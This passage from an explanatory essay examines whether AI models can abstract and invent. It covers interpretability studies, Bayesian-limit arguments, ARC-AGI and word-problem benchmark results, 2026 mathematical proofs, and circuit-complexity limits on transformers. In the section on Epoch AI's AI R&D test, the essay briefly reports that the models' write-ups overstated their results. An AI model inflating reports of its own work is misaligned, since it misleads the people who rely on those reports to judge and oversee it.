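and did so for several circles at once, on which the numbers are spaced differently. When the researchers removed the components that used these circles, the network failed. When they removed the others, it did slightly better.

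Nobody had given the network angles or trigonometry. Gradient descent found a recoding of the kind Clark and Thornton described, and the recoding gave correct answers for pairs the network had never seen. The network had therefore learned an algorithm rather than just grouping similar examples. This doesn't fully answer Marcus, however, because the network learned a separate angle for each of its 113 symbols and couldn't handle a new one.

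Larger models use related methods. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found in 2025 that three mid-sized language models represent numbers along a helix, a spiral that combines circles with a straight line, and add by manipulating it. In *Manifold Pretraining Engineering*, Zhao (2026) built the helix in as a prior by adding a training penalty that pulls each number towards its place on the spiral. For a small model with little arithmetic in its training data, accuracy on unseen additions, averaged over training, rose from 18% to 70%. The gain grew with model size when the amount of data stayed the same, so larger models still needed a good prior. But on a model with seven billion weights, ordinary training reached about 95%, against 100% with the helix, and took about five times as long to reach 90%. In that case, lacking a built-in abstraction mostly slowed learning.

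*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yukang Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a direct search for variables inside language models. The researchers gave open models sequences of arbitrary tokens that followed a rule such as ABA, where the third item repeats the first. They found three groups of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Heads in early layers mark each token with its role, A or B, according to which tokens match. Heads in middle layers use the pattern of roles to predict the next one, and heads in later layers look up which token currently has that role. When the researchers copied the internal representation of a role from one prompt to another, the model's answer changed accordingly.

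That is close to a rule with variables, and it relies on "identical to", one of the ideas Marcus expected to be difficult. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he distinguished networks that implement operations over variables from those that don't, and predicted that only the first sort would succeed. These models seem to be of that sort. Marcus was largely right about what the task requires but too pessimistic about whether training could produce it. The hybrids he favours also have support in industry. The logician Jeremy Avigad told Quanta Magazine, in *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), that companies now see combining machine learning with mathematical precision as the key to general intelligence.

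Training doesn't always find the underlying rule. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* reports that predictive models tested by researchers at MIT and Harvard mostly couldn't apply what they had learned to a slightly different problem. In one case, a transformer that predicted planetary orbits well had not learned Newton's law of gravity in a form it could use to calculate forces. Abstractions can also interfere with each other. The Kempner Institute's *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) describes a way to examine how a model represents concepts and find combinations likely to make it fail, without testing it on examples. So finding an algorithm in one network doesn't guarantee that another network has learned one. But one clear case is enough to refute the premise that trained networks can only group and reweight.

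### Whether transformers can leave the space they learned

Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, makes a modern version of the old argument. He thinks transformers do Bayesian updating very precisely, and that this is also what limits them.

In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) tested the first claim on tasks where they could calculate the ideal answer. In one task, a secret code pairs each of 20 symbols with a different partner, and the model sees the pairs one at a time. After four pairs, 16 partners remain, so an ideal learner gives each a probability of 1/16 and the others zero. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible codes and the model trained on only 100,000, so it could not have memorised the answers. A small transformer matched the ideal uncertainty to within about a thousandth of a bit. Simple networks of similar size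 without attention were much less accurate.

A learner's ability to update depends partly on its architecture. In a task where the model had to look up one of 16 pairs it had just read, the transformer got every answer right and Mamba, a newer design with a fixed-size memory, got 97.8%. An LSTM, an older design that also has a fixed-size memory, did no better than chance.

The companion paper, *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025), compares how attention learns to a standard clustering method, in which a program repeatedly assigns points to groups and then moves each group's centre towards its members. Parts of this account are conjectures. But if it is right, a training process that resembles clustering produced a network that correctly eliminates hypotheses for codes it has never seen, so a system's method of learning need not limit it to computations of the same kind.

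Misra's case for confinement starts from a theorem in the first paper that the predictor with the lowest possible pretraining loss applies Bayes' rule with the training distribution as its prior. In the code task, two symbols never share a partner, so this predictor gives a repeated partner a probability of zero. If someone showed it a code in which every symbol had the same partner, it would still rule out the right answer, like the learner that had never considered powers of two.

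Misra (2025) applies this to science in *Language models*, writing that a model trained on physics from before 1915 would never derive Einstein's relativity, even with unlimited computing power, because it couldn't reject absolute time and propose spacetime. That cutoff is too late, since Einstein gave up absolute time in 1905 and Hermann Minkowski united space and time in 1908. A fair test would use texts from before 1905 or ask only for the later theory of gravity. There is also much less text from that period than a modern model trains on, so a failure might only show a shortage of data.

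*Shannon Got AI This Far. Kolmogorov Shows Where It Stops* (Misra, 2026) contrasts two measures of complexity. The digits of pi look random to anyone counting them, but a very short program can generate them all. Misra claims that deep learning captures the statistics of outputs and never the program behind them. Physicists faced a similar choice after 1887, when Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the aether, the medium that supposedly carried light. Hendrik Lorentz and George FitzGerald kept the aether by proposing that moving objects shrink by exactly enough to hide the motion, while Einstein replaced the framework.

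The modular-addition network is a direct counterexample to the general claim, since it trained only on outputs and found a program. Finding the program also lowers the loss. A model that treats the digits of pi as random has a loss of 2.30 per digit, while one that had found the program that generates them would have a loss of zero. Gradient descent may well fail to find that program, but this would be a failure of search, and no learner has a general method for finding programs from their outputs.

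The theorem also proves less than Misra needs. It describes how an ideal predictor behaves on the kind of data used to train it. The training loss doesn't constrain the predictor's answers to inputs that never occur in training. Agarwal and colleagues limit their claim to inference about the task in front of the model and exclude general choice between models. They also note that the theorem holds for every architecture. On The a16z Show in March 2026, Misra said, "You need a different kind of architecture." But if the theorem is what limits transformers, a new architecture trained the same way would have the same ideal predictor. The limit would come from training, and developers already add reinforcement learning, which has a different objective.

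In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, makes a related case without the theorem. He grants that AI has mastered finding patterns in data and is rapidly mastering formal proof, but argues that it lacks a mechanism for abduction, the invention of new explanations. His main example is general relativity, which Einstein developed with little observational data. Data compression therefore can't account for this kind of creativity, he says. This is a fair objection to compression as a complete theory of creativity. It is less clear that a model lacks any mechanism for new explanations if it can propose ideas, work out their consequences and discard the failures.

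A mathematical result from 2026 shows how hard it is to settle this question by example. Paul Erdős had conjectured that among n points on a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than n. OpenAI reported that a general-purpose reasoning model, with no special training for mathematics, had disproved the conjecture. The disproof contradicted what most experts believed, so the model wasn't merely repeating the consensus in its training text. But when Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) published a shorter version of the proof, they noted that it relies crucially on ideas that, at least in retrospect, go back to earlier mathematicians. Misra can call the proof a clever connection between existing results, which he always allowed that models could make, but one could describe a great deal of human mathematics the same way.

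RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New* (2025) suggested a stricter standard, which is to produce a new scientific concept that makes sense once someone explains it in words. Such a concept would be better evidence than a long calculation, though most working scientists never produce one.

### What is left of the argument

A learner that can only reweight a fixed list of rules will provably never find a rule that isn't on the list. A language model doesn't have this limit, because at every step it gives each possible token a probability above zero. It therefore gives some probability to every finite text, including a statement of any theory that people could write down. But that probability can be very small. If a statement takes 100 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of one in ten, the whole statement has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which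 in practice is as bad as zero.

How hard it is for a model to reach an unlikely idea depends on whether it can check its progress along the way. If an idea takes ten steps, each with a one-in-a-hundred chance of coming out right, a system that can check only the finished idea needs about 10²⁰ attempts, while one that can check each step before going on needs about 100 per step, or 1,000 in all. Clark and Thornton make this point about learning in stages, and it helps explain why AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics and programming, where software can often check the parts as well as the whole. There may be no way to check a new scientific framework like this until it is nearly complete.

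The remaining limit is therefore mostly one of search, and it will be tightest where intermediate steps are hard to judge. Better training could ease it by teaching models to recognise promising ideas. More computing power could also help, though slowly if the number of attempts grows that fast. To establish that the limit is fundamental for machines, critics would need to show that people have some other way of reaching new concepts. Hume called our ability to summon the right idea "a kind of magical faculty in the soul", and Popper denied that there was any logical method of having new ideas. Neither described a mechanism that people have and machines must lack.

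## What tests of abstraction and novelty have found

Researchers can also test for abstraction directly by giving models problems they can't answer from memory. This is difficult because a model's training text may contain almost any published exam question and its answer.

Researchers can invent a new rule for every problem and show only a few examples of it. They can also take a known problem and change details that shouldn't matter, such as the names and numbers, or change the conventions behind a familiar task. For example, 25 + 36 is 62 instead of 61 in base nine, where a column carries over at nine instead of ten. Someone who understands carrying can work that out, but someone who has only memorised sums will answer 61. A lower score on the altered version suggests recall, but the change may also have made the problem harder, since most people are slower in base nine too.

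### The ARC puzzles

Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), the best-known test with new rules, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the first grids contain green outlines on a black background. In the second grids, the black cells inside closed outlines are yellow, while outlines with a gap stay empty. Each puzzle has a different rule, so knowing this one doesn't help with the next. The puzzles assume only basic notions such as objects, counting and simple geometry, which Chollet considers close to innate in people.

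The test has had three versions. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, kept the first version's format but made the rules harder, often by combining several in one puzzle. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a set of permitted actions, but is not told the rules or the goal (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*).

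| Version | Date | System | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | mid-2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | |
| | late 2024 | contest winner | 54% | |
| | December 2024 | o3 (preview) | 88% | about $4,500 per puzzle |
| | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 per puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2025 | contest winner | 24% | $0.20 per puzzle |
| | December 2026 | contest winner | 91.25% | |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | best model at launch | 0.51% | |
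| | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | $26,098 for all the games |
| | late 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

People average 64% on a somewhat easier public set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says that people with no training can solve every puzzle in ARC-AGI-2, though any one person may not be able to solve them all. People can also finish every game in ARC-AGI-3.

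Scores on the games are harder to interpret than scores on the puzzles because they also measure efficiency. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, a program's score on each level is the number of actions a person needed divided by the number the program needed, then squared, with a maximum of 1. If a person needs 10 actions, a program that needs 20 scores 25% and one that needs 100 scores 1%. A low score can therefore mean that a program never worked out the rules or that it worked them out slowly. The human baseline was at first the second-best of ten new players. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, later revised the scoring because a single unlucky choice early in a level could dominate the result, according to its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

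### What raised the scores

More training on similar puzzles gave the first large gain. The 2024 contest winner trained a language model on many altered copies of ARC puzzles, then trained it a little more on the examples in each test puzzle before answering. Chain-of-thought reasoning brought the next gain. OpenAI's score rose from 5% with GPT-4o to 88% with o3, though OpenAI had also trained o3 on public ARC puzzles.

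In 2025 many entrants adopted what ARC Prize (2025) called the refinement loop, in which a program proposes a rule, checks whether it reproduces the example pairs, and revises it if it doesn't. This method suits ARC well because every puzzle includes example pairs that can be used to test a proposed rule.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a 2026 entry that took the same idea further. Several copies of an open language model each write and test programs for a puzzle, and another step inspects and corrects their solutions. The system scored 87% on the public leaderboard, running for twelve hours on four modest graphics chips. At a rental price of a dollar an hour per chip, the whole test costs less than $50, so the rise from 24% in a year did not come from spending more on each puzzle. Frieder credits many complementary design and training choices,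 none of them decisive on its own.

Scores on the games depended a lot on what the software around the model let it remember. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reported that GPT-5.6's score tripled when the software kept the model's earlier reasoning and compressed long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for one model with both the standard software, which lets it keep only the notes it chooses to write, and an alternative that preserves its reasoning from one request to the next.

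| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The weights and the games are the same in both columns, so most of the missing 37 points came from the model losing its reasoning after every move, not from an inability to infer rules. More reasoning also made the test cheaper to run because the model needed fewer moves.

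Other developers found the same pattern. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% by building an agent system around the model. Zeng and colleagues reached 99% on the public games by having models write each game's rules as a program and plan inside it. That figure slightly overstates the method's performance, because when a game went badly with one model, they reran it with another and kept the better score.

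*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with its reasoning preserved and 70.3% with the standard software. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the standard software. The $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed because contest entries have to run offline on limited hardware, and the winning entry scored 72.56%.

### What ARC's creator concludes

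Chollet designed ARC to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. On ARC's games, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It did so by writing down each game's rules in a shorthand it invented, which is close to the program-building that Chollet had long said deep learning lacked. But the scoring formula doesn't count internal computation, so a model can match people in number of actions even if it spends thousands of dollars on reasoning between moves.

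ARC Prize now says that frontier AI can work exhaustively through an open problem once someone has stated it formally. It calls the remaining weakness an "invention gap" and plans to test it with ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. The foundation's stated purpose is to measure whatever gap remains, so it has to replace tests that models can pass, though critics could call this moving the goalposts. Models are also passing the replacements sooner. They took about five years to reach 85% on ARC-AGI-1 but less than six months to reach 99% on ARC-AGI-3, the latter with the model's reasoning preserved.

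### Word problems with changed details

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested recall in *GSM-Symbolic* by turning 100 familiar grade-school word problems into templates and generating 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. The 25 models they tested generally did worse on the new versions, especially when the numbers changed.

Adding one irrelevant clause lowered accuracy far more, by up to 65%. In one problem, someone picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because small kiwis still count, but some models subtracted the five. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models copy reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically, and sceptics have cited the study ever since.

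Two later studies weaken that conclusion. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models on the changed names and numbers. After they accounted for the fact that fifty versions of one problem are not independent tests, only eight models showed a statistically significant change. They also found that the new versions contained larger numbers on average, which explained the change in half of those eight. With only 100 underlying problems, the retest could have missed small drops in the other twelve models, but it still weakens the claim that all the models failed in the same way.

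A different problem with the irrelevant clauses is that many may have been relevant. Apple, where most of the original researchers worked, had not released its clauses, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) generated new ones. With these, GPT-4o's accuracy dropped from 94.9% to 63%, about as much as it had in 2024. A second model then checked the 945 new clauses and classified only 117 as irrelevant. In one rejected clause, three of a basketball player's baskets were later reclassified as two-pointers, which could well change the total. On the 117 clauses that passed, the accuracy of GPT-4o and two newer models fell by between 0 and 2 percentage points.

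A sample of 117 can't rule out a real drop of a few points, but a 30-point drop would have been obvious. Another checking model passed a different set of clauses, and the drop vanished there too. GPT-4o was one of the original models, so its failure was probably due largely to the questions. A person may reasonably wonder why a maths problem mentions five small kiwis, but neither study asked people to solve the same problems.

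### Right answers from the wrong rule

A correct answer doesn't guarantee that a model found the intended rule either. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute, asked three reasoning models to state in words their rules for 480 puzzles from ConceptARC. ConceptARC is a simpler relative of ARC in which each puzzle tests one concept, such as "inside and outside". The researchers compared the models' rules with ones people had written in an earlier study.

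In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row, and one person wrote that as the rule. Claude Sonnet 4, which received the colours as numbers, gave a different rule: find the numbers that occur least often, sort them and return the second smallest. This rule fitted the examples and gave the right answer, but it would break if the colours were numbered differently.

OpenAI's o3 solved 76% of the puzzles in this number format, slightly more than the 73% that people solved from pictures. About 27% of its correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% for people. That gap is uncertain because the researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers. If all of those were unintended, the human figure would be about 26%. Seeing numbers instead of pictures may also lead to rules about numbers, and nobody has tested people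 on the number version.

The result reversed when the puzzles were presented as pictures. Even with software tools, o3 produced the right grid for only 29% of the puzzles, but it stated the intended rule for 40%. Judging o3 by accuracy alone would underestimate its grasp of the concepts with pictures and overestimate it in the other format.

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, checked for shortcuts without interpreting anyone's explanation. They made 1,600 new puzzles, each with three examples and ten test grids. A model that has found the rule should get all ten right, while a shortcut will fail on some. The best open model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%.

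The model got all ten grids right in 23% of puzzles, far more than luck would give. If each grid had an independent 63% chance of success, that would happen in only about 1% of puzzles. The model seems to have found the full rule in some puzzles and part of it in many others. It did best on finding centres, at 83%, and much worse on judging whether things are the same or different, at 36%, as Marcus would have expected.

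The study also found abstractions inside the models. In Qwen's middle layers, puzzles with the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, had similar representations even when the scenes differed. A much smaller network, trained only on these puzzles, got 18% of the grids right with three examples of each rule and 77% with 24. With 24 examples, it solved all ten grids in 58% of the puzzles. The same design could therefore represent many of the rules but needed more examples to find them. Mondorf and colleagues tested only open models, which are some way behind the best commercial ones.

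*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a February 2026 survey by Song, Han and Goodman, collects many more cases. It distinguishes failures intrinsic to language models, failures confined to one field, and lapses in robustness, where a small change in wording changes the answer. It calls the intrinsic failures "fundamental" in the sense that they stem from how current language models work, so a different design or training might still remove them. A collection of published failures can't show how common they are, because researchers rarely write papers about tests that models passed.

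### Hyperpolation and the novelty horizon

In all these tests, someone already knows the rule. Critics doubt that models can discover something nobody knows, and two of them have tried to say exactly what models lack.

Toby Ord's *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) describes hyperpolation, which is generalising in directions the data don't cover. Suppose a surveyor has measured heights along a straight road over a hill. Estimating a height between two measurements is interpolation, and estimating one further along the road is extrapolation. Estimating the height of a field beside the road is hyperpolation, because the measured points don't vary in that direction. If the height at distance x along the road from the top is 100 − x², a natural guess for a point at distance y to the side is 100 − x² − y². That guess assumes a round hill, but a long ridge crossing the road would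 fit the measurements equally well.

Ord links AI systems' lack of fundamental creativity to their limited ability to hyperpolate. The concept is useful, but it doesn't separate machines from people, who also need assumptions such as symmetry to move in a new direction. In mathematics, such an assumption sometimes settles the answer. Leonhard Euler studied an infinite sum, now called the zeta function, for ordinary numbers. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann extended it to complex numbers, which fill a plane instead of a line. Infinitely many functions on the plane agree with Euler's on the line, but only one is smooth in the sense mathematicians require. A model that had learned to look for such conditions could hyperpolate too.

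Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, make a stronger claim. They say that a task lies beyond a language model's novelty horizon if it meets any of three conditions:

1. It requires extrapolation outside the convex hull of the training data, the region that blends of training examples can reach.
2. It requires causal reasoning that the model's learned probabilities don't encode.
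3. It requires information from after the training data end.

The convex hull of the training data is a poor boundary for text. A computer stores text as zeros and ones, and the eight possible lists of three such digits are the corners of a cube. No corner is a blend of the other seven, so if a model is trained on seven of them, the eighth is still outside the hull. The same is true of longer lists, so every sentence that isn't in the training data is outside the hull, yet models write correct new sentences all the time. A different encoding could put some new sentences inside the hull, but the boundary would then depend on an arbitrary choice of encoding.

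The condition about causal reasoning is nearly circular, because everything a language model writes comes from its learned probabilities. If the condition means reasoning that those probabilities can't produce, then models can't do it by definition. The condition about dates is true of a model working alone, but current agents can search the web, read new measurements and run experiments in software.

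Kimuya and colleagues measured a short circuit containing diodes, components that limit the voltage, and asked a language model to write a program that would generate the same kind of data. In the generated data, voltage, current and resistance agreed almost perfectly, with a typical error of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, roughly a computer's rounding error. The real measurements disagreed by about 0.006 ohms because each sensor adds its own noise. The model also made a mistake in physics. Although it was given the full procedure, it kept every voltage below 0.3 volts and so missed the range where the diodes matter.

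The mistake shows that the model modelled an unusual circuit poorly. It is weak evidence about discovery, because the model had no access to the circuit, and a physicist who reported measurements without taking any would be making them up. Nobody can deduce a particular sensor's noise on a particular day, so that limit is fundamental, but it applies to people too. The paper also describes training only as next-token prediction and leaves out reinforcement learning.

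### New proofs and a failed invention

The novelty horizon is hard to reconcile with the mathematics of 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns where the Riemann zeta function equals zero and had been open since 1859. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which software checks every step. The Lean community certified it the next day.

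Alpöge steered the approach and told Zvi Mowshowitz that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was therefore joint work, though it isn't clear how to divide the credit for the central ideas. The software check shows that the proof is correct, but not how new its ideas are.

The model's share was larger in a result on the invariant subspace problem that Anthropic posted on 2 December. An operator transforms a space while keeping its straight-line structure, and an invariant subspace is a part of the space that the operator maps into itself. When a globe spins, for example, points on its axis stay on the axis. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every well-behaved operator on a certain infinite-dimensional space, called a Hilbert space, has an invariant subspace other than the trivial cases of a single point and the whole space. The five-page paper, signed by Claude,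 describes an operator that has none. According to the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal model found the argument, researchers at Anthropic confirmed it, and a formal version passed the proof checkers. Per Enflo and Charles Read had used the same general strategy to build such operators on other infinite-dimensional spaces by the 1980s, but nobody had made it work on a Hilbert space.

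Models did much worse when Epoch AI asked them to invent a method. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), it had two models try to improve on existing ways of training AI and compared the results with a recent human method that the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated their results.

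Epoch AI's research task had a checkable goal, as mathematics does, because anyone could train a model with the new method and measure the gain. But checking a training method costs much more than checking a proof. If one training run costs $50, a budget of $5,000 buys 100 tests of an idea, and random variation between runs can hide a small improvement. A proof checker can establish whether a proof is valid for very little money. Disappointing training results are also harder to interpret, because the cause could be either the idea or a badly chosen setting.

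The comparison is also uneven. People hear when AI solves a famous problem but seldom when it tries and fails, whereas Epoch AI chose its task in advance and reported the failure. The human method was a success picked from a whole field's work, and an ordinary researcher with the same budget might not have found it. The December paper also used an unreleased model.

Epoch AI's results for two newer models suggest that coming up with the idea was only part of the difficulty. These models' training data described the human method, and they did better but still didn't fully solve the task. At least some of the shortfall must therefore come from carrying out the idea, which involves choosing settings, running experiments and reading noisy results. Developers can train models in those skills, though each practice attempt takes far more resources than checking a proof.

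## How much a model can compute per token

A long experiment takes many steps that each depend on the one before. A transformer can take only a limited number of such steps before producing each token, because the text passes through its layers once, in order. A model with 80 layers does 80 rounds of updating whether someone asks it to add 2 and 2 or to check if a 300-digit number is prime. A longer prompt requires more calculation because each layer has more tokens to update, but the layer updates them in parallel, so the number of rounds stays the same.

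Engineers accepted this limit in exchange for speed. An LSTM, the older design that transformers replaced, needs 1,000 consecutive steps to read 1,000 tokens, because each step depends on the result of the previous one. A transformer processes all 1,000 at once within each layer, which suits graphics chips and made it practical to train on enormous amounts of text. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, 2023) shows how this parallelism limits what a transformer can compute.

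### Following five cups

Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone swaps them two at a time.

| Swap | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| places 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| places 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| places 1 and 4 | D C A B E |
| places 3 and 5 | D C E B A |

If the first two swaps change places, the row ends as D A E C B, so the order matters and counting how often each swap occurs isn't enough. But a question like whether the number of swaps was odd or even needs only a count, which attention can take over a whole text in one round.

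Any two consecutive swaps can be combined into a single rearrangement, and so can any two consecutive rearrangements. By combining all the neighbouring pairs at the same time, a machine can reduce 1,024 swaps to one rearrangement in ten rounds. But each doubling of the list adds another round, so a network with a fixed number of layers runs out of layers if the list is long enough.

With four cups or fewer, a fixed number of rounds of counting is enough for a list of any length, but nobody knows a way to do that with five.

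### The class TC0

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that everything a transformer computes in one pass lies within TC0, the class of problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve within certain limits on depth and size. Each threshold gate works like the output of a perceptron. The circuit's depth, the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, must stay the same however long the input gets. The total number of gates may grow, but no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

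The proof assumes that the model stores each number using bits proportional to the logarithm of the text's length. For a million tokens, the base-two logarithm is about 20. Models in use mostly work with 16 bits or fewer, so the assumption fits them reasonably well. Without some limit on the bits per number, a single number could hold unlimited information and the proof would fail.

TC0 contains many problems, including multiplication, sorting and the parity problem that the perceptron couldn't solve. Whether it contains the cup problem depends on another class, NC1, whose circuits use gates with only two inputs but whose depth can grow in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. The pairing shortcut shows that the cup problem is in NC1. In 1989 David Barrington proved that it is also among the hardest problems in NC1, meaning that if TC0 contained it, TC0 would contain all of NC1.

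Most complexity theorists believe that TC0 is smaller than NC1, but nobody has proved it. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) still treated the separation as a conjecture in October. Neither class appears in the 40 theoretical computer science headings of *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of results from the same month. In November Anthropic released a proof separating two algebraic classes, VP and VNP, but it provides no technique for separating the traditional classes, as Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Separating the traditional classes is hard because a proof must rule out every possible circuit. Proving that P and NP differ would require showing, among other things, that every possible set of neural-network weights fails, as Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head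 that Wears the Crown* (2026).

A few problems are provably impossible to solve in a single pass, such as working out who wins the board game Hex from any position on a board of any size. As far as anyone knows, a chain of thought of practical length wouldn't solve them either.

The theorem also gives only an upper bound on what one pass can do, so a problem inside TC0 may still be too hard for a real model to learn. Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories of transformers with experiments and found that predictions that a problem would be hard were much more accurate than predictions that it would be easy. Parity, for example, is in TC0, yet small transformers couldn't learn even their training examples, which suggests a problem with training rather than with what the network could represent.

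### What happens without a chain of thought

We can't use a theorem about inputs of unlimited length to predict whether a particular model will lose track after 20 swaps or 20,000. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured when models lose track, using a close relative of the cup problem. Each step rearranges five objects in one of 60 ways, and the model has to give the overall result, so a random guess is right one time in 60.

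Researchers trained small transformers to answer without a chain of thought, and gave them the correct running result at every position so that a lack of feedback couldn't be the cause of failure.

| Layers | Steps tracked in one pass |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 8 |
| 4 | about 30 |
| 8 | about 110 |

The last figure may be too low, because the longest inputs had only 128 steps. Models that wrote out each running result were right every time, even at 128 steps. When the researchers replaced those results with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing (1.7%). Reinforcement learning didn't change this.

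He and colleagues describe the guessing rate as a ceiling for every transformer that runs a fixed number of times. That can be true only if TC0 and NC1 differ, since otherwise a shallow circuit could solve the task. One of their control tasks also has 60 possible answers, and a shallow circuit is known to solve it, yet the models without a chain got only 25% right at 128 steps. A collapse in accuracy on long inputs therefore doesn't prove that a task is beyond a single pass, because training may not have found the solution.

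The same reservation applies to ordinary mathematics. On two problem sets, MATH-500 and AIME, erasing the chain of thought lowered open reasoning models' accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the chain's sentences lowered it by at most 4.5 points, while shuffling individual tokens did as much damage as erasing the whole chain. The chains clearly carried information that the models used. But a model that has learned to use a chain of thought may do badly without one, whether or not it could have learned to solve the problems without it.

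### Writing the steps down

A chain of thought helps because each token the model writes becomes part of its input. After the first swap, the model can write "B A C D E" and then apply the second swap to that row. Each pass has to follow at most one swap, and the number of sequential steps can grow for as long as the model keeps writing.

How much this adds depends on how the length of the chain grows with the length of the problem.

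| Length of the chain | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| fixed | nothing outside TC0 |
| proportional to the logarithm of the input | nothing outside TC0 |
| proportional to the input | the cups, and any task that needs only a fixed amount of memory while reading |
| any fixed power of the input | every problem in P |

*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) proves the second row by counting the possible chains. For example, if a problem has 1,024 symbols and the chain has ten yes-or-no tokens, only 1,024 chains are possible. A circuit can check all of them in parallel and keep the one the model would have written, so writing the tokens in sequence gains nothing.

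Merrill and Sabharwal proved the last two rows in 2024 for transformers with small changes to how they normalise their numbers. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. A transformer can simulate such a computer by writing a token for each of its steps. A chain of polynomial length can't take the transformer beyond P, because computing each token also takes only polynomial time. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved a more detailed version in the same year, showing that a chain of T steps is enough for any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve. These theorems guarantee that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

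Writing out the running results requires one pass through the whole network per token. With a five-token row for each swap, 1,024 swaps take 5,120 tokens. He and colleagues tried to reduce this by training four-layer models to write only some of the running results, but none did better than guessing. Their theorems don't explain that failure, because a model of the same depth could track about 30 steps in one pass and should have managed two or three at a time. Training is the more likely cause. If the conjecture holds, the theorems do rule out fitting the reasoning for an ever longer task of this kind into a handful of tokens.

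The steps in a long chain also have to be accurate. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake 37% of the time, and at 99.9% per step this rises to 90%. Qwen3-32B, an open model that answered the same problem in words, was right 62% of the time after four rotations of an object and 29% after eight, even with its full chain. Small models trained specifically for the task made no errors at 128 steps, so the larger model's errors were not due to a limit on chains in general.

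### Looping inside the model

A written token also carries little information. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each one carries at most about 17 bits, whereas the model works internally with a list of thousands of numbers. Some researchers therefore send those numbers through the same layers again instead of turning them into text.

In early 2025, Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained a language model of this type with 3.5 billion weights. It has two layers at the start, four in the middle that can repeat, and two at the end. With 32 repetitions, the text passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, though the model stores only eight. More repetitions raised its scores on reasoning tests, up to roughly the amount of computation an ordinary 50-billion-weight model uses. Later that year, the looped Ouro models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights, matched ordinary models with up to 12 billion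 on many benchmarks. Their developers found that looping helped a model combine the facts it had stored but didn't let it store more.

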